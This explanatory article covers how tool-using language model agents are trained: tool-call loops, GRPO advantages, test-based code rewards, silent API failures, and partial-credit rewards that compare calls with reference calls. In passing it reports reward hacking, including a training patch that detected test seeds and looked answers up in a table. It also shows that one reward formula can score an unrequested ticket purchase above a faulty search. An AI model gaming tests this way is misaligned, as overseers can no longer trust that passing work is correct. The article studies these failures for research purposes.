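# Training signals for language model agents that choose tools and interpret their outputs

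## How an agent calls a tool and how it is trained

A language model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests. The model alone can only produce text, but through the software it can query a database or book a flight, then continue writing with the result added to its input. Developers call each such facility a tool. They train models to use tools by showing them good examples or by scoring their attempts. In both cases, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A training signal is the information that guides this adjustment, such as a recorded example or a yes or no from a program that checks the booking. A request to a tool can be right in one respect and wrong in another, but most signals measure only some of these respects.

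### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks for refundable flights from Boston to Denver on Friday 11 December 2026. The agent has two tools, `search_flights` and `book_flight`, which take the same four parameters: `origin`, `destination`, `date` and `refundable`.

Before the model writes anything, the application supplies a definition of each tool. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, a definition has a name, an optional description in plain language, and a schema, which lists the parameters and their types. For the search tool it might look like this, in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

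```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "List flights on sale for one date.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin":      {"type": "string",  "description": "Airport code, e.g. BOS"},
      "destination": {"type": "string",  "description": "Airport code, e.g. DEN"},
      "date":        {"type": "string",  "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "refundable":  {"type": "boolean", "description": "true = refundable fares only"}
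    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date", "refundable"]
  }
}
```

The model receives all of this as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, the definitions go into the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, and use up tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) like any other text there. The model does not see the tool's code. If `search_flights` ignores the `refundable` setting for one airline, the model cannot tell that from the definition.

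The model now writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its parameters:

```json
{"name": "search_flights",
 "arguments": {"origin": "BOS", "destination": "DEN",
               "date": "2026-12-11", "refundable": true}}
```

Writing this call has no effect by itself, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The surrounding software, often called a harness, picks out the name and the arguments, runs the search, and appends the tool result to the context, the text the model has before it. A model may write several calls at once, so each call carries an identifier for matching it to its result, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The software then invokes the model again with the longer context, and the model either writes another call or answers the user. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use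 and The Road to Today's Agents* fits this loop into about a dozen lines of code, which execute any calls in the model's output and append the results, repeating until the output contains no calls, and then return the text.

A turn is one pass through the loop, made up of the model's output and the result that follows, and a run is one complete attempt at a task. The shortest sensible run here is a search followed by an answer. If the user then says to go ahead, the agent calls `book_flight` with the same four values, and this call, unlike the search, involves a payment.

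Training uses the same loop with a trainer in place of the application. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* documents a setup in which the trainer generates text, parses the calls, executes them against an environment and feeds the results back. The environment is usually a practice copy of the tools and their data, because a real business such as an airline would not accept thousands of trial bookings. It may also contain a simulated customer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (Cheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses one for retail customer service, and its loop stops when the episode ends or the agent reaches its turn limit.

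So a run is one stream of tokens with two sources. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, write the probability of a run $\tau$ as

$$P_\theta(\tau \mid x; \mathcal{T}) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}, o_{<t}; \mathcal{T})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tools, $z_t$ the model's $t$-th token, $o_{<t}$ the tool results received before that token, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. The product includes only the model's own tokens. Tool results appear to the right of the bar as conditions, so they affect the probabilities of all later tokens, but the formula includes no probability for the results themselves.

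### Six questions about a call

There are at least six things to ask about the search call above.

1. Does it parse? The software has to be able to split the text into a tool name and arguments. One missing brace can prevent that.

2. Does it obey the schema? The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) tests whether the named tool exists, whether the argument names match the definition with no required one missing, and whether each value has the declared type. A call to `find_flights` fails, and so does one that sets `refundable` to the word "yes" where the schema wants true or false. A call that passes these first two questions is a valid call.

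3. Does it run? Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, separate interface validity, which is the schema's business, from execution validity, which depends on conditions at the moment of the call. The airline's server may be down, or the date may lie in the past. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server reports such failures inside the tool result with an error flag, so that the model can correct the call and try again. Where the second question ends and the third begins depends on whoever wrote the schema. The one above accepts any string as a date, so "next Friday" makes a valid call that the server then rejects. A stricter schema would have stopped it earlier.

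4. Does it ask for what the user meant? Swap `origin` and `destination` and the call is still valid, still runs, and returns perfectly real flights from Denver to Boston. *Gecko* (2026) has a similar case from finance, where a company's name passes as a string although the tool needs a ticker symbol such as AAPL. The choice of tool matters here too. Because `book_flight` takes the same arguments as `search_flights`, changing one word in the call turns an enquiry into a purchase, and a schema check has no grounds for objecting.

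5. Does it help the task? A useful call makes success more likely than it would be without the call. Repeating a search from a moment ago, with identical values, asks for exactly what the user meant and will normally add nothing. The opposite also happens. If the refundable search comes back empty, a second search with `refundable` set to false departs from the letter of the request, yet it lets the agent tell the user that seats exist at non-refundable fares.

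6. Is its result read correctly? Say the search returns four flights and the fourth carries a non-refundable fare, because the tool did not apply the filter to that airline. This is a silent failure: a tool result that reports success but does not answer the request as sent. An agent that presents all four as refundable has made a faultless call and given a wrong answer.

Other writers divide the list differently. Sigdel and Baral group wrong tools, irrelevant queries and idle repetition under "semantic misuse", which merges the fourth question with the fifth. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes an evaluator that separately scores whether the situation called for a tool, whether the agent chose the right one, whether the calls came in the right order, and whether the arguments were correct. The distinction between the fourth and fifth questions matters for training because comparing the call with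 the user's words can reveal swapped cities, but spotting a pointless repeat requires knowing what the agent had already found out.

The second and third questions each depend on the answer to the one before. A call that does not parse cannot be checked against a schema, and software that enforces the schema will not run a call that breaks it. After that the order is looser, as the deliberate search for non-refundable seats shows. The sixth question concerns what the model writes after the call, so inspecting the call cannot answer it.

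A signal that settles one of these questions may provide no information about the next. OpenAI's strict mode, for example, makes calls adhere to the schema, which settles the first two questions, but it does not prevent a call with the cities swapped. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes constrained decoding, the general technique of restricting the model's output to text that fits a format, as "a floor rather than a ceiling", and recommends measuring the correctness of calls separately from their format. An error-free reply from the airline's server is evidence on the third question only. All six questions can affect the result of a check on the final answer, but that result alone does not show which of them caused a failure.

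### Learning from examples and from attempts

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take recorded runs they consider good and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to write the same tokens in the same context. A record for the flight request would contain the user's message, the search call, the list of flights and a correct summary of that list, and the model would learn to reproduce the call and the summary.

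Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts, making those that score higher more likely. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as a common foundation for training agents. GRPO evaluates each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task.

The trainer takes one task and lets the model attempt it several times. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the runs differ. With agents, one whole run counts as one member of the group, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual group at only four to eight runs because each is expensive to produce. Every run $i$ then receives a final reward $r_i$, a single score given at the end. The score might come from a check on the answer or the booking, or, in some designs, from agreement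 with a reference call, the call that a dataset records as correct. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) defines the advantage of run $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A positive advantage means the run did better than its group's average, a negative one that it did worse.

Suppose an agent attempts the flight request four times. The first run searches and reports the flights correctly. The second swaps the cities, and the third searches for the wrong date, 12 December. The fourth makes the same search as the first but tells the user that a non-refundable fare is refundable. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first run gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

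If all four runs had failed or all four had succeeded, every numerator would be zero and the group would provide no training signal. The standard deviation in the denominator would also be zero, so implementations such as *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) add a small constant to it. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full.

The division also gives rare successes more weight. When rewards are only 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success receives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 when half the runs succeed and about 2.65 when one in eight does. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely available training program, warns that the division can bias training according to how hard a task is, and describes a setting that turns it off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook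 on this kind of training, notes that turning it off reduces the weight of tasks on which the model nearly always fails but occasionally succeeds, which may be the tasks it can learn most from.

With the advantage in hand, the trainer changes the probabilities of the tokens in the run. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

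where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A positive $A_i$ rewards raising that probability and a negative one rewards lowering it. The clipping removes the incentive once the ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, which keeps one lucky run from changing the model too much. *DeepSeekMath* sets this beside SFT in a common formula for the update. SFT gives every recorded token a weight of 1, so it can only pull the model towards what is in the record. GRPO's weights depend on the advantage and can be negative, so the model can also learn to move away from something it did.

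Wang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both state that the advantage is normally the same for every token the model wrote in the run. A loss mask, a list of zeros and ones over the tokens, usually keeps the tool results out of the update. In the flight example, the search call in the fourth run was correct, but it gets −0.58 because the model later misread the results. The identical call in the first run gets +1.73, so the net effect is still to encourage that call. If the second and third runs had also made the correct search and then misread the list, the three negative advantages would have cancelled the positive one, leaving no net encouragement for a correct search. Any needless repeat of a call in the first run also gets the full +1.73.

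Salesforce's engineers make an exception for malformed tool calls, giving the tokens that caused the error a fixed negative advantage regardless of the run's overall reward. A call that swaps Boston and Denver is not malformed, so it still takes the advantage of its run.

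## What running code can prove and what a tool result can prove

A program is easier to score than a flight search, because someone can write down in advance what the program should output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, give the standard reward for training a model to write code. Each problem comes with a set of tests, and each test pairs an input $I_i$ with the output $O_i$ that a correct program must produce. The trainer runs the model's program $C$ on every input and assigns

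$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_i) = O_i \text{ for every test } (I_i, O_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A single wrong output reduces the reward to 0. The reward doesn't depend on how the program works, so two programs with almost no lines in common can both earn 1.

The tests are useful because they record what someone wanted, independently of how the model understood the request. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gives an example from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, which silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The fix was to delete the four lines that did the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead added a warning about a future change, left the conversion in place, and submitted its work. All five submissions failed the hidden tests, which came with the real fix.

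A tool result is not independent of the call that produced it. If an agent swaps Boston and Denver in a request to an airline's server, the server has no record that the user is in Boston, so the mistake carries over into the result. At best, a result shows that the server answered the request as sent, and often it does not show even that.

### Successful replies to the wrong question

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four calls to a commercial people-search service that lets callers filter by seniority and company size. The service's term for a vice-president is `vp`, and its format for a range of 51 to 200 employees puts a comma between the two numbers.

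| Seniority | Employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned HTTP 200, the status code for success, and no error message. The schema declares seniority as a plain string, so `vice_president` is valid, and the result of zero seems to mean that companies of this size have no vice-presidents. The third call looks even better because its result is large and plausible. The error is only detectable from the fourth call, which has no range but returns the same count as the third, so the server must have ignored the third call's hyphenated range. Judging by the first row, more than four in five of those 160,884 people work at companies of the wrong size.

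To find out what predicts silent failures, Li and colleagues took valid calls to 27 vendors and changed one value at a time to imitate mistakes a language model might plausibly make. None of the 111 bad calls failed silently when the schema stated the constraint, for instance as a list of permitted values, but 44 of 61 did when only the description mentioned it. This is because a validator, which can enforce only what the schema contains, checked calls before they reached the vendors and caught 110 of the 111. Only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public interface descriptions had any constraint that a machine could check.

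The same study gave twelve models ordinary search tasks using one such parameter, whose description showed only one of at least eighteen accepted terms. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts, but in none of 89 attempts when the schema included the full list. Counting those 88 calls as model errors in training would penalise the models for a gap in the documentation. The live calls all went through Monid, a service the authors are affiliated with, and the vendors are not a random sample. The count of public descriptions does not depend on Monid.

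Information can also be lost between the database and the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific resources available through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to research databases, and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. They traced 52 to the database's API, the interface it offers to other programs, and 25 to the wrapper, the code that adapts the API for agents. For example, AMPSphere, a catalogue of antimicrobial peptides, displays predicted activity on its website but omits it from its API. An agent that looks up a peptide there gets a well-formed record with no sign that the prediction exists. The auditors designed their test cases to target failures they already suspected, so the results don't show how often ordinary calls fail.

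### Lasting actions, changing data and unrecorded intent

A trainer can run a program thousands of times in a closed container and then discard the container, but can't discard a real booking that way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that an agent exploring a live site could repeat an irreversible action ten thousand times. Identifying the dangerous tools also takes work. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these labels are only advisory. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools by how far a user can reverse their effects. For 118 of the 481 tools where a comparison was possible, the draft rating differed from the one implied by the server's own labels.

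In a practice environment, an agent can make mistakes without causing lasting damage. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives each run a private session on a purpose-built server and resets it to the same starting state, which also makes runs repeatable. However, the server can only fail in ways its builders anticipated. Li and colleagues make this objection to simulators that generate replies from documentation, since documentation doesn't mention failures such as a service silently discarding a filter.

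Recorded answers become unreliable when the data behind them change. A list of available seats may be out of date within the hour, while the expected output of a sorting program will still be right in ten years. *TimeWarp* (2026) gives this as a reason not to test agents on the live web. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that personalisation and rate limits can also make identical requests return different results. Li and colleagues saw a small change when the same query returned 3,216,043 records and then, two calls later, 3,216,042. If the data change between GRPO's attempts at one task, one attempt can score higher than another for reasons unrelated to the model.

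An agent can also complete the same task in several acceptable ways. It can find the cheapest refundable seat with one filtered search, or list every fare and read through them. Different programs can likewise solve the same problem, so tests check only their outputs. For a booking task, a checker can do something similar by inspecting the database afterwards. But many tool tasks leave no database change to inspect, and end in a recommendation or a summary for which nobody has written down the one right output.

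Sometimes the missing information is what the user meant. One service in the *SilentProbe* study lists cars, and its description gives the possible conditions as used or new. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested used ones in all 23 attempts, although the service also accepts an undocumented code for certified cars. The calls were valid and returned real used cars. Li and colleagues admit that their probe cannot detect this mistake, because the only evidence of it is in the user's request.

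### Code as a tool

Many agents can use a code interpreter, which falls between the two cases. Running a program shows exactly what it computes but, as with any other tool, doesn't show whether that was the right thing to compute.

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to answer thirty questions about European statistics, such as the gap between female and male unemployment. The model had to write a Python program that fetched the answer from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Necula posed each question three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

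| What the model received | Programs that ran | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and dataset name | 71 | 25 |
| Plus a card explaining the dataset's codes | 69 | 46 |
| Plus up to three attempts, with error messages | 90 | 69 |
| Plus up to three attempts, without error messages | 87 | 69 |

In the first condition, 39 runs selected the wrong slice of the data, such as the wrong population group. With the card, only 4 did. Extra attempts also helped, but the error messages apparently did not, since resending the original request without saying what had failed produced the same 69 correct answers. The comparison is rough because it covers one model and thirty questions, and a difference of about twelve points either way remains possible.

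Even with three attempts, roughly one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. This is partly because a new attempt followed only when a program crashed or broke a safety or format rule, so a program that ran smoothly but reported the wrong unit never got a second try. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. An agent that already verified its plans against execution results still gave plausible wrong answers, with no sign of trouble, on 405 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks. A system with stricter checks during the run reduced this to 289.

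Necula could count these errors only because a separate answer key existed, taken from copies of the data saved on 31 August 2026. Even with this key, the checker marked correct figures as wrong in a first version of the experiment, because the instructions did not specify how to report units and rankings. This lowered the score of the condition with error messages by 23.4 points.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

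Code tests are less trustworthy than they look. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults used to compare coding agents. About one in five of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents turned out to be wrong, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

Wrong programs get into training data in the same way. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 recorded runs that developers had kept for training because the patches passed their tests. Using comparisons of how the patches and the true fixes behaved when run, an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. One of these checked for the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table included in the patch.

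A weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, so these errors do not average out over many attempts as random noise would, and one might expect training to drive the model towards such programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in an experiment with a preregistered main comparison and criterion. Two groups of five training runs, each 400 steps long, used GRPO on the same 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, starting from the same model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one group, the reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per exercise replaced the originals. Zhang then scored all the models with the larger kind of test suite on 292 exercises that they had not trained on.

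The stronger tests gave an advantage of 0.20 percentage points. The upper confidence bound was 0.75, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the largest tolerable loss. However, the weak tests had rewarded many incorrect programs. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite, Zhang's audit found that 47.57% were wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for different reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

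Rewarding wrong programs that passed did so little harm partly because of how GRPO assigns advantages. A correct program and a wrong one that both pass get the same advantage, so a group containing both gives no reason to prefer the wrong one. The whole positive advantage goes to errors only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups where anything passed. The untrained model was also already making the same mistakes, and their share of the rewards did not grow during training. Experiments with two other small models gave the same main result. Runs of 800 steps with those models also showed no growth in that share, although a modest rise could have gone undetected for one of them.

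It would be rash to conclude from these small models on easy exercises that weak tests are harmless in general, and there is evidence against it. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on competition problems with tests designed to break nearly correct programs. The model scored 67.84 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, compared with 65.41 when trained with the previous tests. Adding partial credit for passing some of the tests raised the score to 68.39.

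Tests can also reject correct work, which may be the more harmful error. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection built from real software projects, and found that 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. In one task the agent had to add a warning, and the hidden test required the original developers' exact wording, which the task never gave. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on a sample of the original tasks. Adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference, but those tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches, and the benchmarks' own tests also accepted some wrong patches. Tests added to make checking stricter can also depend too closely on the reference solution. According to *Patch correctness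 in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks for this reason.

Code tests and tool results therefore still differ, though less sharply. A code test states what was wanted. It may do so poorly, but anyone with a counterexample can show where the test fails and correct it for all later runs. A tool result on its own includes no statement of what was wanted that could be corrected in this way.

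### Checking a result without knowing the answer

Some wrong results can be detected without knowing the right answer, because they contradict other results from the same tool. For example, if a catalogue reports 120 tissue samples that passed quality control, but 150 that passed quality control and came from tumours, at least one count is wrong, because adding a filter cannot raise a count.

This rule catches a server that joins two conditions with "or" when the request said "and". It misses a server that ignores the second condition, which would report 120 both times. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use a stricter relation:

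$$N(F) + N(F_{<k} \land \neg C_k) = N(F_{<k})$$

$N(F)$ is the number of samples that match a filter $F$ with $k$ conditions, $F_{<k}$ is the filter without its last condition $C_k$, and $\neg C_k$ is the negation of that condition. For example, the number of tumour samples and the number of other samples must add up to the total number of samples. A server that ignores the tumour condition returns 120 for both groups, which adds up to 240 when the total is 120.

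Their system, SilentGuard, sends these extra queries itself and withholds a count that fails twice. It has two simpler checks for other cases. One rejects any parameter not on the tool's published list. The other changes a filter's value and checks whether the count changes, since changing an ignored filter has no effect on the count.

Dip and colleagues found silent failures in 11 of the 15 public research APIs they checked. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225. They then ran seven open-weight models on a catalogue with planted faults. With SilentGuard, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, while accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%. Most of the improvement came from answering that the count could not be determined, and correct answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. On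 six kinds of fault invented after SilentGuard was finalized, wrong answers fell less, from 61.1% to 24.5%.

The results on nine real APIs were more encouraging. With one filter misnamed in the documentation, wrong answers dropped from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Here the parameter list alone produced the full improvement. It listed the allowed names, so the agent could often repair the call, whereas a failed sum shows only that some number is wrong.

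Of 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs, 61 allowed at least one exact check of this kind, including all 43 searches and lists but only 5 of the 16 lookups by identifier. These checks can miss consistent errors. For instance, a server that matches the beginnings of words instead of whole words still returns counts that add up. The counts also add up when the server correctly answers a mistaken request. If the user wants to leave from Boston but the agent searches for flights from Denver to Boston, the refundable and non-refundable flights still add up to the total for that route.

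## Rewards for matching a reference call

Swapped cities are easy to detect if someone has already written down the correct call. Many datasets of recorded conversations between users and tool-using assistants contain such reference calls. A trainer can show the model a conversation up to some point, let it write the next call, and score that call by its similarity to the recorded one.

Qian and colleagues trained models this way on 4,000 examples. Half came from ToolACE, a general collection that includes requests the assistant should answer without a tool. A quarter came from xLAM, where one turn may need several calls. The last quarter came from a version of Hammer with randomized tool and parameter names, so a model has to read the descriptions. The researchers split longer conversations into single steps and put the earlier steps in the prompt.

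### How ToolRL scores a call

ToolRL's reward has two parts. The format score is 1 if the output contains the required sections in the right order, such as some reasoning followed by a tool call, and 0 otherwise. The correctness score compares the model's calls $P$ with the reference calls $G$ in three respects:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_P \cap N_G|}{|N_P \cup N_G|}$$

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|\mathrm{keys}(G_j) \cap \mathrm{keys}(P_j)|}{|\mathrm{keys}(G_j) \cup \mathrm{keys}(P_j)|}$$

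$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in \mathrm{keys}(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

$N_G$ and $N_P$ are the sets of tool names in the reference and in the model's output, so $r_{\text{name}}$ is the share of names that the two have in common. The second line does the same for parameter names, within each pair of calls. The third adds a point for every reference parameter whose value the model reproduced exactly. When there are several calls, the trainer pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total, $R_{\max}$. The highest possible total, $S_{\max}$, is 1 for the tool names, plus 1 for each reference call, plus 1 for each parameter in those calls. The last step rescales the result:

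$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

This runs from −3 to 3, and adding the format score gives a final range of −3 to 4.

In the flight example, the reference is the `search_flights` call with its four values, so $S_{\max}$ is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The two sixes cancel, and the correctness score is simply the total minus 3. Suppose the model makes four attempts, all in the right format:

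| Attempt | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact call | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4.00 |
| Wrong date | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.00 |
| `refundable` left out | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| `book_flight`, same arguments | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 |

The last two rows are in the wrong order. The software would reject the call that lacks the required `refundable` parameter, and nothing would happen. The `book_flight` call would buy a ticket the user has not agreed to, but it scores higher. The tool name is worth only one of the six points, and the model can earn the other five with the wrong tool.

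In practice, the reward may work differently from the written formula. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same training data, describes a version that compares parameters only between calls with the same tool name. Under that version, the booking has no call to be compared with, so its total is 0 and its reward is −3 + 1 = −2.

### From rewards to advantages

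The table below gives the GRPO advantages of the four attempts. The last column shows the advantages under an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

| Attempt | Formula as written | Paired by tool name | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact call | +1.69 | +0.89 | +1.73 |
| Wrong date | −0.39 | +0.46 | −0.58 |
| `refundable` left out | −0.91 | +0.35 | −0.58 |
| `book_flight` | −0.39 | −1.70 | −0.58 |

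Pairing by tool name correctly ranks the booking last, but the booking's score is so low that it lowers the group's average below the scores of the two faulty searches. Training therefore makes the wrong date more likely, although it encourages the exact call about twice as strongly. This problem should go away as the model stops choosing the wrong tool. For example, in a group of three exact calls and one wrong date, the wrong date gets −1.73.

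The main argument for partial credit is that it can provide a training signal when no call in a group matches the reference exactly. For example, a group might contain two searches that omit `refundable`, one search with the wrong date, and one booking. An all-or-nothing reward gives all four zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Pairing by tool name gives +0.66 to the wrong date, +0.54 to each omission and −1.73 to the booking, so the model at least learns to search instead of buying. The formula as written also gives a signal, but it favors the booking. Its rewards are 3.00, 3.00, 2.75 and 2.75, and dividing by their small standard deviation produces advantages of +1 for the higher two, which include the booking, and −1 for the others.

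### The benchmark and ToolRL's ablations

Most of the evidence on these rewards comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that tests whether a model writes the right calls. Its single-turn questions fall into a "non-live" part with synthetic data and a "live" part with real-world data. Each part has questions that need one call, offer several candidate tools, or need several calls at once. Version 3 also has multi-turn tasks and tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none is relevant. The overall score is roughly the average of the non-live, live and multi-turn scores.

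Qian and colleagues used BFCL to test how much it matters how finely the reward gives partial credit. They compared their original reward with three stricter versions. The first gives credit for a set of tool names or parameter names only if the whole set is right. The second gives credit for a call's parameters only if all their names and values match. The third gives credit only if the complete set of calls matches.

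| Correctness reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Exact sets of names | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| Exact parameters for each call | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
| Exact match of everything | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

The smallest model scored nearly ten points lower with the coarsest reward than with the finest, while the 3B Qwen model scored less than two points lower. The Llama model, which also has 3 billion parameters, scored eight points lower, so larger models may still need partial credit.

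The coarsest reward also hurt the two models in different ways. The 1.5B Qwen model's score on the non-live questions that check the form of the call fell only from 77.96% to 76.44%, but the share of cases in which it recognized that no tool was relevant fell from 56.44% to 12.24%. The Llama model's score for recognizing irrelevant tools barely changed, but its score on those non-live questions fell from 74.38% to 52.00%. The idea that partial credit helps because it provides a signal in more groups fits the Llama result better than the Qwen result.

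Another ablation added a reward that rose with the length of the model's reasoning, up to a maximum of 1 at a length of 512. The models wrote more, but their calls did not reliably improve. The 1.5B model's score fell from 46.20% to 33.23% and the 3B Qwen model's from 52.98% to 48.89%, while the Llama model's rose slightly, from 44.10% to 44.98%. Raising the target length gradually during training gave all three models lower scores than the original reward. The 1.5B model again became worse at rejecting irrelevant tools, recognizing them in only 4.52% of cases under the fixed target.

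### Partial credit or all or nothing

Zhang, Dong and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about partial credit in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. Their reward is 1 if the output has the right format and the call matches the reference in its tool name and every argument, and 0 otherwise. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, because the trainer parses both calls before comparing them.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model with the all-or-nothing reward and with two rewards that gave partial credit, then tested the results on the single-turn parts of BFCL. The all-or-nothing reward reached 84.82%. Giving 0.2 for the right format even when the call was wrong lowered the score to 83.74%, and giving another 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58%. Most of the second loss came from the live questions, where the score was 76.61%, compared with 80.38% for the all-or-nothing reward.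 Zhang and colleagues attribute it to reward hacking, in which the model learns to earn partial credit without getting the whole call right.

The two studies tested different kinds of partial credit. Tool-N1 gives 0.2 for a correct tool name whether one argument is wrong or all of them are, so the model earns nothing for improving the arguments until they are all correct. ToolRL gives most of its points for the arguments. The amount of data also differed. Tool-N1 had almost 70,000 examples after filtering, so it had less need to extract a signal from every group.

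Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compare the two rewards more directly in *MATCH*, training the same 7B model with each on ToolRL's 4,000 examples. They also test a third reward, designed to remove the credit that a wrong tool can earn. A call with the wrong tool name scores 0. The right name earns 0.4, the exact set of parameter names adds 0.3, and, if those names are right, the exact set of values adds another 0.3. In the flight example, the exact call scores 1, the wrong date 0.7, the omission 0.4 and the booking 0. The corresponding advantages are +1.28, +0.47, −0.34 and −1.42, which is the desired order.

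The table shows results on BFCL and on API-Bank, a benchmark of dialogues involving 73 tools. In the columns marked "curriculum", each pass through the data used only examples close to the model's current level and some harder ones.

| Reward | API-Bank | BFCL | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.47% | 53.91% | 64.82% | 57.38% |
| ToolRL | 64.32% | 57.73% | 65.33% | 60.05% |
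| Gated by tool name | 66.67% | 59.62% | 72.19% | 62.87% |

ToolRL's reward beat the all-or-nothing reward in every column, which counts against the view that a 7B model does better without partial credit. The gated reward scored higher still, by about two points without the curriculum and by more with it. The exact weights made little difference. Seven ways of allocating them scored between 69.32% and 72.50% on API-Bank, whereas rewarding the tool name alone scored 64.15%.

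It is less clear that the gate caused the gain. If ToolRL's reward already pairs calls by tool name, as Liang and colleagues describe it, the gate had nothing to fix, and the gain would have to come from other differences, such as the stricter treatment of parameter names. The improvement over ToolRL's published API-Bank scores also varied by model, from 0.7 points for the 1.5B Qwen model and 1.2 for the 3B one to 6.5 for the Llama model.

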